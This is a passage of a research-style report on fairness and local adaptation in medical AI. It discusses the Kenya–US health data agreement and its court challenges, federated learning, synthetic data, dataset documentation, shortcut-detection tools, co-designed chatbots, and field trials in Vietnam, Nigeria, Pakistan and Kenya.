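These terms were tighter than those in an earlier draft, which, according to Health Policy Watch, would have given the US unfettered access to Kenya's health data. Kenya's health secretary, Aden Duale, told The Star (2025) that fears of mass data sharing were unfounded. A US spokesperson, quoted in allAfrica's *U.S. Says Only Epidemiological Data Will Be Shared*, likewise said the data was for tracking diseases such as malaria and HIV and would not identify patients.

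#### What the critics disputed

The phrase "to the maximum extent practical" allows exceptions. It was also unclear whether Kenya would add up the records before sending them or the US would do so afterwards. Maleche directs KELIN, a Kenyan health and human rights organisation. In KELIN's *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025), Kenyan civil society groups warned that adding up the records only on the US side would defeat the purpose of sharing totals. Even totals can identify someone in a small group, such as the only teenager with HIV in a village.

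Legal experts disagree about how much the agreement restricted the US. Maleche and colleagues cite its articles to say that the US could not use the data for other purposes. Munga and Mosero say that there were no binding limits on later use or on passing data to third parties, so companies might have trained AI models on it. Both accounts raise a similar practical worry that Kenya had no clear way to check what the US did with the data. Maleche and colleagues describe this as ownership without control.

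The US deals are less closely linked to AI than some coverage suggests. African Business describes them as partly an attempt to get training data for US technology companies, while the US says it needs the data to protect itself from pandemics, especially since leaving the World Health Organization. Monthly totals of malaria cases could help a model forecast outbreaks but not read X-rays. The fear that data will be extracted for medical AI therefore applies mainly to individual records and genetic data from patients or pathogens.

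Reports conflict on whether the agreement covered genetic data. Munga and Mosero say that it covered genomic and pathogen data. But Kenya's government said it had not signed a specimen-sharing agreement, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. Officials also said that Kenya would share outbreak data only if its regulators approved and the data related to work the US supported. The US template had asked countries to share specimens for 25 years.

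The agreement also lacked clear terms on what Kenya would receive if its data led to a new drug, test or vaccine. Kenya would have had to negotiate such benefits later, case by case. Zimbabwe gave a similar reason for leaving its own talks. Nick Mangwana, permanent secretary of its information ministry, said the US had not guaranteed access to any resulting products or offered its own disease data in return.

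#### What the courts decided

Kenya's High Court first suspended the parts of the framework that dealt with health data, after a petition from the Consumers Federation of Kenya. It then suspended the whole framework on 19 December 2025, in a case brought by Senator Okiya Omtatah. According to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal* (2026), the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. The judges thought that stopping the programme could interrupt treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and that some patients might die. They did not rule on whether the deal was constitutional.

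On 8 December 2026, High Court Justice Patricia Nyaundi ruled that the process behind both agreements had breached Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation, transparency and accountability. She declared both agreements void with immediate effect, according to KELIN's news report on the judgment (2026). Xinhua (2026) also reports that the ruling took effect at once.

The government had argued that it would mainly share anonymous totals. Mensah reports that the judge rejected this defence because the agreement also allowed Kenya to share personal information in some circumstances. The judge ruled that the deal did not need parliament's ratification, but that the government could not decide alone to give a foreign country data it had called a national strategic asset. She also rejected the argument that the case was premature, because a credible threat to people's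 rights was enough to bring it.

The Attorney General and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner both asked the judge to delay the ruling's effect for 30 days, and the judge refused. Maleche and colleagues want the Commissioner's office to scrutinise and approve agreements like this one. But the office asked for the same delay as the government's lawyer, which raises some doubt about how strong a check it would be.

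The case also shows a weakness in Lemma's claim that countries lose nothing by refusing to share data. Kenya's government told the Court of Appeal that blocking the deal would threaten programmes serving about 1.4 million people. When aid and data are part of the same agreement, a country that refuses to share its data may lose the aid too. It is also hard to say how much Kenya was being paid for its data, because the $1.6 billion was mainly for medicines, health workers and other services.

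The ruling's effect on that funding was not immediately clear. The reported reasons for the ruling concern public consultation and privacy, not who should profit from Kenyan data. Kenya could negotiate a new agreement, consult the public properly and comply with its data protection laws, and still get no guaranteed share of the benefits. Most of the other African countries that signed similar deals also have data protection laws, and Munga and Mosero expect they could face similar challenges.

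## Shared code, federated training, synthetic data and documentation

In 2021, Norori and colleagues proposed several remedies that would let hospitals help improve models without sharing patient records. A hospital can release a trained model, help train one while keeping its records on site, or publish artificial images in place of real ones. Other remedies concern what people know about a dataset and who has a say in the design.

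### Sharing code and weights

A developer can release a model's training code, weights and inference code separately. Training code fits the model to the data. The weights are the model's internal numbers after training. Inference code prepares a new image and runs the trained model on it.

A hospital in another country can use the weights and inference code to run the model on its own patients and count the errors in each group. To fine-tune the model, it also needs training code, which it may have to write itself. Training code alone is much less useful. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild a model from its training code without the original data and settings.

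They checked how often researchers release a usable model, looking at 268 studies from 2022 in five leading radiology journals.

| Type of model | Studies | Usable model available |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional regression | 120 | 88 (73%) |
| Deep learning | 113 | 13 (12%) |
| Other | 35 | 6 (17%) |
| All | 268 | 107 (40%) |

The overall figure of 40% is misleading. A regression model is a short formula that researchers can print in the article. Most of the image-reading models discussed so far use deep learning and have too many weights to print, so researchers have to put them online. Only 25 of the 113 deep learning studies came with training code. None of the 17 that worked with X-rays or mammograms released a usable model.

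Counts from other fields are similarly low, although they cover code rather than weights. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 371 studies, found that 17.5% shared at least part of their code, including those that offered it on request. The share was 15.8% up to 2023, which implies 19% for the later studies, but the increase is small enough to be due to chance. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a review of cervical cancer models, found available code for only six of 153 studies, while 20 used freely available data.

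Companies have a commercial reason to keep their models private. *From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation*, a dental imaging review, lists proprietary software among the reasons for restricted access, along with patient privacy and hospitals' own rules. Lee and colleagues suggest that companies offer online demonstrations. A hospital could then try a product on its own images without receiving the model's weights, but it couldn't fine-tune it.

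Some developers do release everything. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* gives the example of RETFound, a foundation model for eye images whose published weights other teams can fine-tune for new diseases. The paper also warns that shared code is often poorly documented.

Sharing weights helps most when a model was trained on too few patients from some group, or when patients at a new hospital differ from those in the training data. Staff there can find the problem and fine-tune the model on their own patients' records without sending them abroad. Shared weights help much less when the label is faulty, because fine-tuning on local billing data would still train the model to predict cost instead of need.

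### Federated learning

Norori and colleagues note that even recordings of brain waves, which researchers usually treat as anonymous, can identify a person. This is one reason why they recommend federated learning. The usual procedure is:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients for a short time.
3. The hospitals send back their adjusted weights, but no records.
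4. The server averages the weights and sends out the new model, and the process repeats.

The averaging step is

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

where w_k is the set of weights from hospital k, n_k is the number of patients it trained on, and n is the total for all hospitals. A hospital with more patients therefore has more influence.

Suppose hospital A has 9,000 patients, mostly with pale skin, and hospital B has 1,000, mostly with dark skin. One number in the model sets how strongly redness counts as a sign of inflammation. Training at hospital A gives 0.8 for this number, and training at hospital B gives 0.2, because redness is harder to see on dark skin. The server calculates

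0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The shared model is close to what suits hospital A and far from what suits hospital B. More rounds of training may not help. If each hospital's training moves the number halfway from the shared value to its own best value, the average settles at 0.74 no matter how long training continues.

If the two hospitals pooled their records, hospital A's patients would dominate in much the same way, because ordinary training counts every patient equally. Federated learning is therefore not the source of the imbalance. A large network can also do better than a single number because it can learn to treat redness differently on different skin.

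The server could give both hospitals equal weight, which would make the number 0.5. Each of B's patients would then count nine times as much as each of A's. This would help hospital B but hurt hospital A, and make the model depend more on the peculiarities of B's 1,000 patients. Equal weighting would not help a small group spread evenly across both hospitals. If 5% of the patients at each hospital are Black, they have 5% of the influence under either rule.

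Federated training has worked with real hospital data. In *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (2021), Dayan, Roth and colleagues trained a model across 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen patients would need. Averaged over the sites, its AUC was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site. Hospitals that had seen few severe cases benefited markedly, perhaps because their own models had lacked examples of them. But the comparison was between hospitals, so it doesn't show whether gaps between groups of patients narrowed.

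Federated learning can also widen such gaps. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, found that a few participants whose data led to biased models could spread that bias to everyone else through the shared weights, resulting in more bias than in a model trained on all the data in one place. Their datasets were not hospital records, so the size of the effect in medicine could differ.

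A hospital that joins a federated training network should compare the shared model with its own for each patient group before switching. Someone has to coordinate these checks, because no single team can see all the records. If one hospital records ethnicity and another does not, nobody can calculate results by ethnicity for the whole network.

### Synthetic data

To make synthetic data, developers train a second model, called a generator, on real records or images. They then use it to produce new examples of a group or disease that is rare in the data, and add these to the training set. Norori and colleagues suggested this for skin images.

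Ktena, Wiles and colleagues tested the idea in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). They used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps, to generate tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Training classifiers on these as well as real images made diagnosis more accurate for under-represented groups, especially on images from sources outside the training data. The generators could also learn from real images without a diagnosis, so some of the benefit may have come from real patients whose images the classifier could not otherwise have used.

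The gains from synthetic images can be small relative to the number added. In *Synthetically Enhanced* (2024), Khosravi and colleagues added up to ten times as many synthetic chest X-rays as real ones, and the AUC rose by at most about 0.02. Synthetic images cost little to produce once the generator works, so even a small gain may be worthwhile, but they aren't a substitute for recruiting patients.

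A synthetic data generator learns what a group looks like from the examples it is trained on. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 10 units among patients in some group, and a developer has data from 25 real patients in it. The average of those 25 will typically be about 2 units away from the group's true average (10/√25), and a generator trained on them will reproduce that error. If the developer generates 2,500 synthetic patients, their average will look accurate to within about 0.2 units (10/√2,500) but will still be about 2 units off. For the learning curves described earlier, the group's sample size is still 25.

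Synthetic data can help when the generator can apply what it learns from one group to another. It might learn what a fungal infection looks like from images of pale skin, learn what dark skin looks like from images of healthy patients, and then produce images of the infection on dark skin. That works if the infection looks the same on both apart from the background colour. But inflammation often isn't red on dark skin, and a generator trained without examples of this would probably make it red. The open skin collections that Wen and colleagues counted had far too few images labelled as dark skin for a generator to learn how dozens of diseases look on it.

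For the same reason, developers need to test the trained model on real patients. A model trained on synthetic images that wrongly show inflammation on dark skin as red would do well on synthetic test images with the same error. Doctors who know how a disease looks on dark skin can reject bad images, but synthetic data was meant to reduce the need for that expertise.

### Documenting datasets

Developers can account for a fault in a dataset only if someone has documented it. The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024, set out what dataset creators should record and how developers should use that information.

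The project used the Delphi method, in which experts vote on a list of proposals, comment and vote again. The first round had 194 participants, and a meeting of 26 people settled the final wording in June 2023. A proposal needed at least 70% of the votes at the meeting to be accepted. The voters in the online rounds came from 25 countries. The project's total of 58 countries includes people who only looked at a draft online.

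Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for the people who create datasets. Among other things, they should state:

- where the data came from, who paid for it, and which uses to avoid
- which groups the dataset includes, which are missing, and why
- whether patients reported details such as ethnicity themselves or someone else assigned them
- how much information is missing, and whether more is missing for some groups
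- which devices took the measurements, and whether they are less accurate for some patients
- whether anyone altered the data or added synthetic records

The item on devices would let a developer exclude readings from oximeters that perform badly on dark skin, but it would not correct those readings.

The other 11 recommendations are for people who use datasets. These users should identify groups that may be at risk of worse health outcomes, check how the data's limitations affect those groups, and report how well the model works for each one. Alderman and colleagues want the recommendations to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist. They also say missing documentation should count as a limitation.

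Developers need each patient's characteristics to test how well a model works for different groups, but in some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. In such cases, the recommendations allow a dataset to give only totals for each group. This makes patients safer, but nobody can use the dataset to check whether a model works for those groups.

The recommendations are voluntary, although funders and regulators can require them. *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* (Arora, Alderman and colleagues, 2023) found 30 earlier standards, frameworks and similar publications. Two from 2018, a "datasheet" and a "nutrition label" for datasets, offered templates. The experts it surveyed generally wanted guidelines but disagreed about how to put them into practice.

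### Software that searches datasets for shortcuts

Written documentation depends on people noticing a problem, and some shortcuts are invisible to them. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool that checks a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. The team came from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's publication in July 2026. G-AUDIT extends the method in *Data AUDIT* (2023), which handled only images, to text and tables.

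The tool needs a dataset with labels and some recorded attributes, such as age, hospital or image size. For each attribute it calculates two scores. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. In the earlier example of two hospitals, pneumonia showed on 40% of X-rays at one and 5% at the other. The uncertainty about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia is 0.77 bits if the hospital is unknown and 0.63 bits on average if it is known, so the hospital's utility is 0.14 bits. If pneumonia were equally common at both, the utility would be zero, and recognising the hospital would not help a model predict the label. The tool also adjusts the score for chance.

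Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the image. The tool trains a model to predict, for example, the hospital from each X-ray and measures how much its predictions reveal about the actual hospital. Sometimes an attribute is detectable only because it is correlated with the disease, as when older patients are more often ill. For datasets where this could happen, the tool trains separate predictors for sick and healthy patients.

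An attribute with high scores on both measures could become a shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on a public collection of 25,331 skin images labelled as malignant or benign, excluding images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
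| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most suspicious attributes had nothing to do with the patients. Image size probably indicates which camera or clinic a picture came from, and a model could still detect the original size after the researchers resized every picture to the same dimensions. A developer who checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed these attributes.

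To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and made it about as informative as the year or image size. They trained a diagnostic model on these images. When they tested it on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was easy to see and its meaning had completely reversed.

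An expert still has to judge what the tool flags. In 34,386 intensive-care records from MIMIC, ventilator use and missing temperature readings were both easy to detect. Ventilator use is a real sign of severe illness, but a missing temperature reading may reflect a ward's routine more than the patient's condition.

Shortcuts can also depend indirectly on patient group. In doctors' notes from Johns Hopkins, medical specialty was a better indicator of two of three kinds of stigmatising language than race or sex. But all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat those groups differently.

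A dataset can get a good result from G-AUDIT and still be unfair. Skin colour had a utility of zero because it revealed nothing about the diagnosis, but a dataset with almost no dark-skinned patients could get the same score and produce a model that performs poorly for them. The tool also doesn't check whether the labels are correct, and it can only assess recorded attributes.

Other tools look for shortcuts in a model's internal features instead of in the dataset. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines several such methods and found agreement among them more reliable than any single method. In tests on artificial data with no shortcut, three of 12 methods raised false alarms, but requiring at least seven to agree eliminated these. That requirement can miss weak shortcuts, because only five methods detected the weakest one.

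Explainable models, another of the 2021 proposals, offer a further check. Some methods produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the result, which could reveal that a model relies on a hospital's printed mark instead of the lungs. Heat maps are less useful when traces of the hospital are spread across the whole image. Compton and colleagues' network could usually identify the hospital from a tiny patch at the centre of an X-ray, so a heat map centred on the lungs is little evidence that a model isn't using those traces. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* found that few studies had examined whether explanations differ between groups of patients.

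### Involving patients and health workers

Participatory science means that scientists and non-scientists produce knowledge together. In medical AI, this is often called co-design, and patients, carers and health workers can help choose the problem, design the system and decide how to judge it. This addresses causes of bias that arise before anyone collects data, and problems in how people use the finished system.

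A Chinese team compared co-design with training on local data while building PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist. In *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*, the team recalls planning to train the chatbot on recorded conversations between patients and primary care doctors, including village doctors. A community health worker warned that this would "just teach it our old problems".

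Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the full study in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. They worked with 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses from 11 provinces. The participants tried to provoke harmful or biased answers from the chatbot and helped set its priorities, such as simple language and a conversation of eight to ten turns. The chatbot ran on a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

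The researchers then made a second version by fine-tuning the model on 515 recorded consultations from rural clinics and urban health centres. Both versions interviewed 300 simulated patients, and experts scored the resulting reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had written each one.

| Task | Co-designed version | Same version, fine-tuned on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | 4.56 | 3.86 |
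| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Ordering tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The fine-tuned version gave no diagnosis for 30% of patients who needed one, and suggested no tests for 39%. It learned these shortcuts from the recorded consultations, which averaged between about one and a half and four minutes depending on the province. It also picked up the doctors' unfriendly tone.

This is good evidence that local data can make a model worse if the data come from rushed consultations. The problem resembles a faulty label, because the model learned what doctors did instead of what patients needed. Transcripts of the recordings may also make the consultations look less thorough than they were, because a doctor who can examine a patient doesn't have to say everything aloud.

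The evidence for co-design is weaker than the team suggests. Both versions had been through co-design, and the fine-tuning tended to override the resulting instructions. The experiment shows that training on these consultations did harm, but not how much co-design had helped. Measuring that would require a third version, built without the patients and health workers. The expert panel had also helped refine the co-designed version, and the panel's scoring criteria came from the same process.

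Tao and colleagues then tested the co-designed chatbot in a randomised trial with 2,069 participants at two hospitals in western China. Specialists spent 3.1 minutes with patients who had used it, compared with 4.4 minutes with those who had not, and consultations were shorter at every level of education and income. Patients who had used the chatbot also found communication easier. The trial compared the chatbot with no chatbot, so it adds no evidence about co-design itself.

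*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what participation can add. It describes a chatbot for use outside hospitals. In a pilot with 20 patients in Beijing, 12 preferred speaking to typing, so the team added speech recognition. In a rural pilot, poor connections meant that only four of ten people in mountainous areas finished a consultation. The engineers made the chatbot work offline and use less data, and the completion rate in later technical tests was 98%.

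No audit of the training data would have found those faults. People who couldn't type or connect would have been missing from the chatbot's records, and its results for everyone else would have looked good.

Participation did not remove every gap. In the trial that followed, all 2,113 participants used the chatbot, and half first watched short videos on how to talk to it. The videos improved people's understanding of their health needs by 0.73 points in towns but only 0.53 in rural areas, even though rural residents had helped test the system. Li and colleagues could see this difference because they recorded where each participant lived and reported the results separately.

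## Local capacity to build, adapt and test medical AI

When patients in rural China could not stay connected to a medical chatbot, the developers' own engineers made it work offline. A clinic that imports a finished product usually has to ask the company for such a change, and the company may have little reason to make it for a small or poor market.

In the *Nature* essay *Better data sets won't solve the problem* (2024), computer scientist Nyalleng Moorosi argues that AI for Africa should be developed in Africa. Moorosi says that language models from big technology companies consistently do worse in African languages, so it is time to focus on local solutions. Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues likewise find in *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (2025) that the benefits of these models are largely absent for some 2,000 African languages.

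According to *African Researchers Build AI That Speaks Local Languages*, researchers at the University of Cape Town trained a small model, MzansiLM, on South Africa's 11 official written languages, and it beat larger global models on some language tasks. They also built a new dataset, so the example supports the case for both local development and better data.

Moorosi's essay is about language models, and this report extends its argument to medicine. The argument applies most directly to software that converses with patients or processes their notes. X-ray images don't depend on language, but patients, equipment and available treatment still differ from place to place.

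The claim that places need local capacity can mean four different things, and each would need different evidence:

- They need to be able to test imported systems. This is true if a product can work well in one place and badly in another, and nobody can reliably tell in advance where it will fail.
- They need to be able to adapt imported systems. This is true if local changes, such as a new threshold or fine-tuning, make an imported model much more useful.
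- They need to build their own systems. This is true if locally built models do better than imported ones that local staff have already adapted, or if imported models are too expensive or unreliable to depend on.
- They need to decide which problems to work on. This is true if outside developers overlook serious local diseases and locally chosen projects do more for patients' health.

Building is the most demanding of these, and a country could do the other three without it.

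### A cut-off score for tuberculosis

More than ten million people develop tuberculosis each year, and public health authorities never hear about more than three million of them, according to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. Software that reads chest X-rays can help find these people where radiologists are scarce. It gives each X-ray a score, for example from 0 to 1, that rises with the probability of tuberculosis. Health workers send everyone whose score is above a threshold for a confirmatory test, usually of sputum coughed up from the lungs.

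The best threshold for screening software depends on where it is used. Suppose two towns each screen 10,000 adults, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and each town's laboratory can do 1,000 confirmatory tests. In town B, many people have scars on their lungs from earlier tuberculosis, which raise the scores the software gives them. At a threshold of 0.5, the software flags 90 of the 100 sick people in either town, along with 495 healthy people in town A and 1,980 in town B. At 0.7, it flags 80 of the sick people, along with 198 healthy people in town A and 792 in town B. Town A can therefore use 0.5 and find 10 more sick people, but town B needs 0.7 for its laboratory to test everyone flagged.

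| Town and threshold | People flagged | Sick people among them | Cases the laboratory can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.5 | 585 | 90 | 90 |
| A, 0.7 | 278 | 80 | 80 |
| B, 0.5 | 2,070 | 90 | about 43 |
| B, 0.7 | 872 | 80 | 80 |

Town A does better with a threshold of 0.5. In town B, that threshold flags twice as many people as the laboratory can test, and if the laboratory tests them in the order they arrive, it will miss more than half of the cases. Raising the threshold to 0.7 nearly doubles the number of cases it finds. If town B's laboratory could do 2,100 tests, 0.5 would be the better choice there too. The right threshold therefore depends on the laboratory's capacity as well as the patients, and no collection of X-rays includes that information.

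The World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommends this kind of software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. *Beyond overall accuracy* explains that the recommendation comes with local calibration of the threshold and continued monitoring. In 2025 WHO reported that six products met its standards, but set no universal threshold for them.

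WHO advises health programmes to decide what share of tuberculosis cases they want to find, then use local data to choose the threshold, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*. In its handbook, WHO also advises them to consider the range of X-ray findings among local people with and without the disease, as *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* notes.

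The most direct way to calibrate a threshold is to X-ray a sample of people, give all of them a sputum test whatever their score, and count the missed cases and false alarms at each possible threshold. This takes many tests because tuberculosis is rare. If 1% of people have it, a sample of 5,000 will include only about 50 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 90% could be wrong by about eight percentage points in either direction.

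Many researchers have saved money by testing only people with symptoms or suspicious X-rays. As a result, little is known about how well the software works for people who feel healthy and whose X-rays are only slightly abnormal. The software may also give more false alarms for people who have had tuberculosis before, and people with HIV can have unusual X-rays, which affects how many cases it finds.

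Mozambique's national programme started with the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.5 until it could do its own calibration, according to *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*. At the HIV clinic in that study, doctors made decisions without the score, which limited the harm a poor threshold could do. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes local calibration in Tondo, a district of Manila.

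### A British model in two Vietnamese hospitals

A new threshold changes which patients a model flags but not how it ranks them. A model that ranks local patients badly needs further training. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Dung and colleagues, 2024) compared further training with the alternatives, using a model that uses blood tests and vital signs to predict whether a patient has COVID-19.

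Researchers trained a model on records from Oxford and tested it at four English hospital groups, where its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.82. They then tested it on 3,431 intensive care patients at two infectious disease hospitals, in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi. They also fine-tuned it on data from Vietnamese patients and trained new models on Vietnamese data alone.

| Model | AUC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUC in Hanoi |
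|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Built on the same hospital's patients | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| Built on the other Vietnamese hospital's patients | 0.608 | 0.639 |
| British model, fine-tuned at the same hospital | 0.707 | 0.650 |
| British model, fine-tuned at the other Vietnamese hospital | 0.656 | 0.653 |

The unmodified British model was little better than chance in Hanoi. At the threshold chosen in Britain, it wrongly flagged about 85% of the uninfected patients at both hospitals as infected. Every model trained on data from Vietnamese patients did better. In Ho Chi Minh City, fine-tuning the British model worked significantly better than training a new one from scratch. In Hanoi the two approaches were about equal, and chance could explain the small difference.

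A fairly small amount of local data made a difference. When Yang and colleagues trained a model at a hospital, they kept 60% of its records for testing, which left at most about 730 patients for training in Ho Chi Minh City and 640 in Hanoi. The Oxford data covered more than 115,000 people, but only 701 of them had COVID-19, so the British model was not trained on many more infected patients than the Vietnamese models were.

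The drop in performance may have been due to the mix of patients rather than differences between the two countries. The British patients had come to emergency departments for all kinds of reasons, while most of the Vietnamese patients were severely ill with COVID-19 or another infection. It is much easier to tell COVID-19 from a broken leg than from bacterial pneumonia. The British model might also have performed poorly in a specialist hospital in London. Whatever the cause, a hospital with this problem needs to adapt the model. Even the adapted models ranked patients only moderately well.

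Some of the errors in the data would be easiest for local staff to correct. One patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was recorded as 11 grams per litre, which is extremely low. Yang and colleagues suspect that someone entered the value in grams per decilitre, a unit ten times larger, in which 11 would be unremarkable. Hospital staff could check the original result.

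The Vietnamese records also lacked some measurements that a fuller version of the British model used. The researchers filled the gaps with artificial values based on British patients. This raised the unchanged model's AUC only from 0.577 to 0.590 in Ho Chi Minh City and from 0.515 to 0.522 in Hanoi, much less than training on Vietnamese patients did.

### Heart screening in Nigeria

The Vietnamese results support adapting imported models, but they don't show that every country has to build its own, and a trial in Nigeria is evidence that some don't have to. The trial concerned peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart around the time of childbirth. The condition affects about one in 96 births in northern Nigeria, the highest reported rate in the world, and its symptoms can resemble the normal effects of pregnancy.

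*Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of US-developed algorithms at six Nigerian hospitals. The trial randomly assigned 1,232 women who were pregnant or had given birth within the past year to usual care or to screening with the algorithms. A digital stethoscope recorded signals from the heart, and software immediately estimated whether the heart was pumping too weakly. An ultrasound scan then showed whether the software was right.

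Screening with the stethoscope found 24 cases among 587 women (4.1%), compared with 12 among 608 women (2.0%) who received usual care. A second algorithm, which read a standard electrocardiogram (ECG), found 20 cases (3.4%), but the improvement over usual care could be due to chance. At the first visit, the stethoscope software caught 22 of the 23 women whose hearts were pumping weakly, even though nobody had retrained it on Nigerian patients.

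The trial does not show how much of this gain came from the AI. Every woman in the screening group had an ultrasound scan at the start, while the others had one only if usual care led to it. The researchers counted a case in the screening group only if the software had flagged it, but another simple test followed by a scan might also have found cases that usual care missed. Outside the trial, hospitals would need to scan about one in five of the women screened, because the software also flagged 100 healthy women.

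It is also unclear whether finding more cases helped the women. Twelve women died in the screening group, five of them from heart or circulatory disease, and three died in the usual-care group, all from heart or circulatory disease. The difference in total deaths was statistically significant, but it was one of several exploratory comparisons and was based on few deaths. The researchers reported no serious adverse events related to taking part.

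#### The work behind the trial

The imported algorithms needed a lot of local work. Adedinsewo, Onietan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments*, explain that the apps for the stethoscope and a portable ECG device were not available in Nigerian app stores, so the team had to buy tablets in the US and install the apps there. Two ECG machines broke down, probably because of unstable mains voltage, and the manufacturer's local staff could not repair or replace them. Electrical interference also affected some ECG recordings until staff ran the machines on batteries.

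Five of the six hospitals still used paper records, which made it hard to find out what had happened to patients. Some sites had to hire or train women to do the tests, because many patients in northern Nigeria would not undress in front of a man. Nigeria has no national death registry, so the team phoned patients and relatives. For months, one family said that a woman was well but out of town, when she had died. Better training data for the algorithm would not have solved any of these problems.

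#### The same algorithm in Pakistan

The ECG algorithm's good results in Nigeria did not guarantee good results elsewhere. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the algorithm on women from four countries. The developers had trained the earlier version on about 94,000 Mayo Clinic patients in the US, whose average age was 61.5. For the newer version, they added about 346,000 Mayo patients, including 38,000 women aged 18 to 49.

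| Version | AUC, Nigeria | Cases found, Nigeria | AUC, Pakistan | Cases found, Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.929 | 13 of 17 | 0.801 | 4 of 18 |
| Newer | 0.997 | 17 of 17 | 0.887 | 4 of 18 |

More data from American patients improved the ranking in both countries, but the newer version still missed 14 of the 18 cases in Pakistan. It also gave no false alarms among 209 healthy Pakistani women, which suggests that its threshold was too high for the Pakistani group. Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that pregnant women and new mothers may need separate thresholds.

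The Pakistani hospital used a brand of ECG machine that was rare in the algorithm's data, and its staff estimated heart function by eye. No other hospital in the study used that brand, so the results cannot show whether the machine, the measurements or the patients caused the algorithm's worse performance there. Even so, anyone relying on the Nigerian results would have greatly overestimated how well the algorithm would work in Pakistan, which strongly supports local testing.

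### An OpenAI model in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Its AI Consult tool sends a patient's notes, without names, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the clinician a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red warning before they continue, but they don't have to follow it.

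*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. Because the ratings depended on written notes, some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

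A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients and measured how often treatment failed within 14 days, for example because patients came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians used AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured AI, but chance could explain the difference.

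The tool again improved the notes, and reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

#### Years of preparation

Penda started the groundwork long before it used GPT-4o. It introduced electronic records in 2017 and automatic reminders based on fixed rules in 2019 and 2020. Within a year of the reminders, along with other efforts to improve care, its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose without AI from the national level of 40% to more than 90%.

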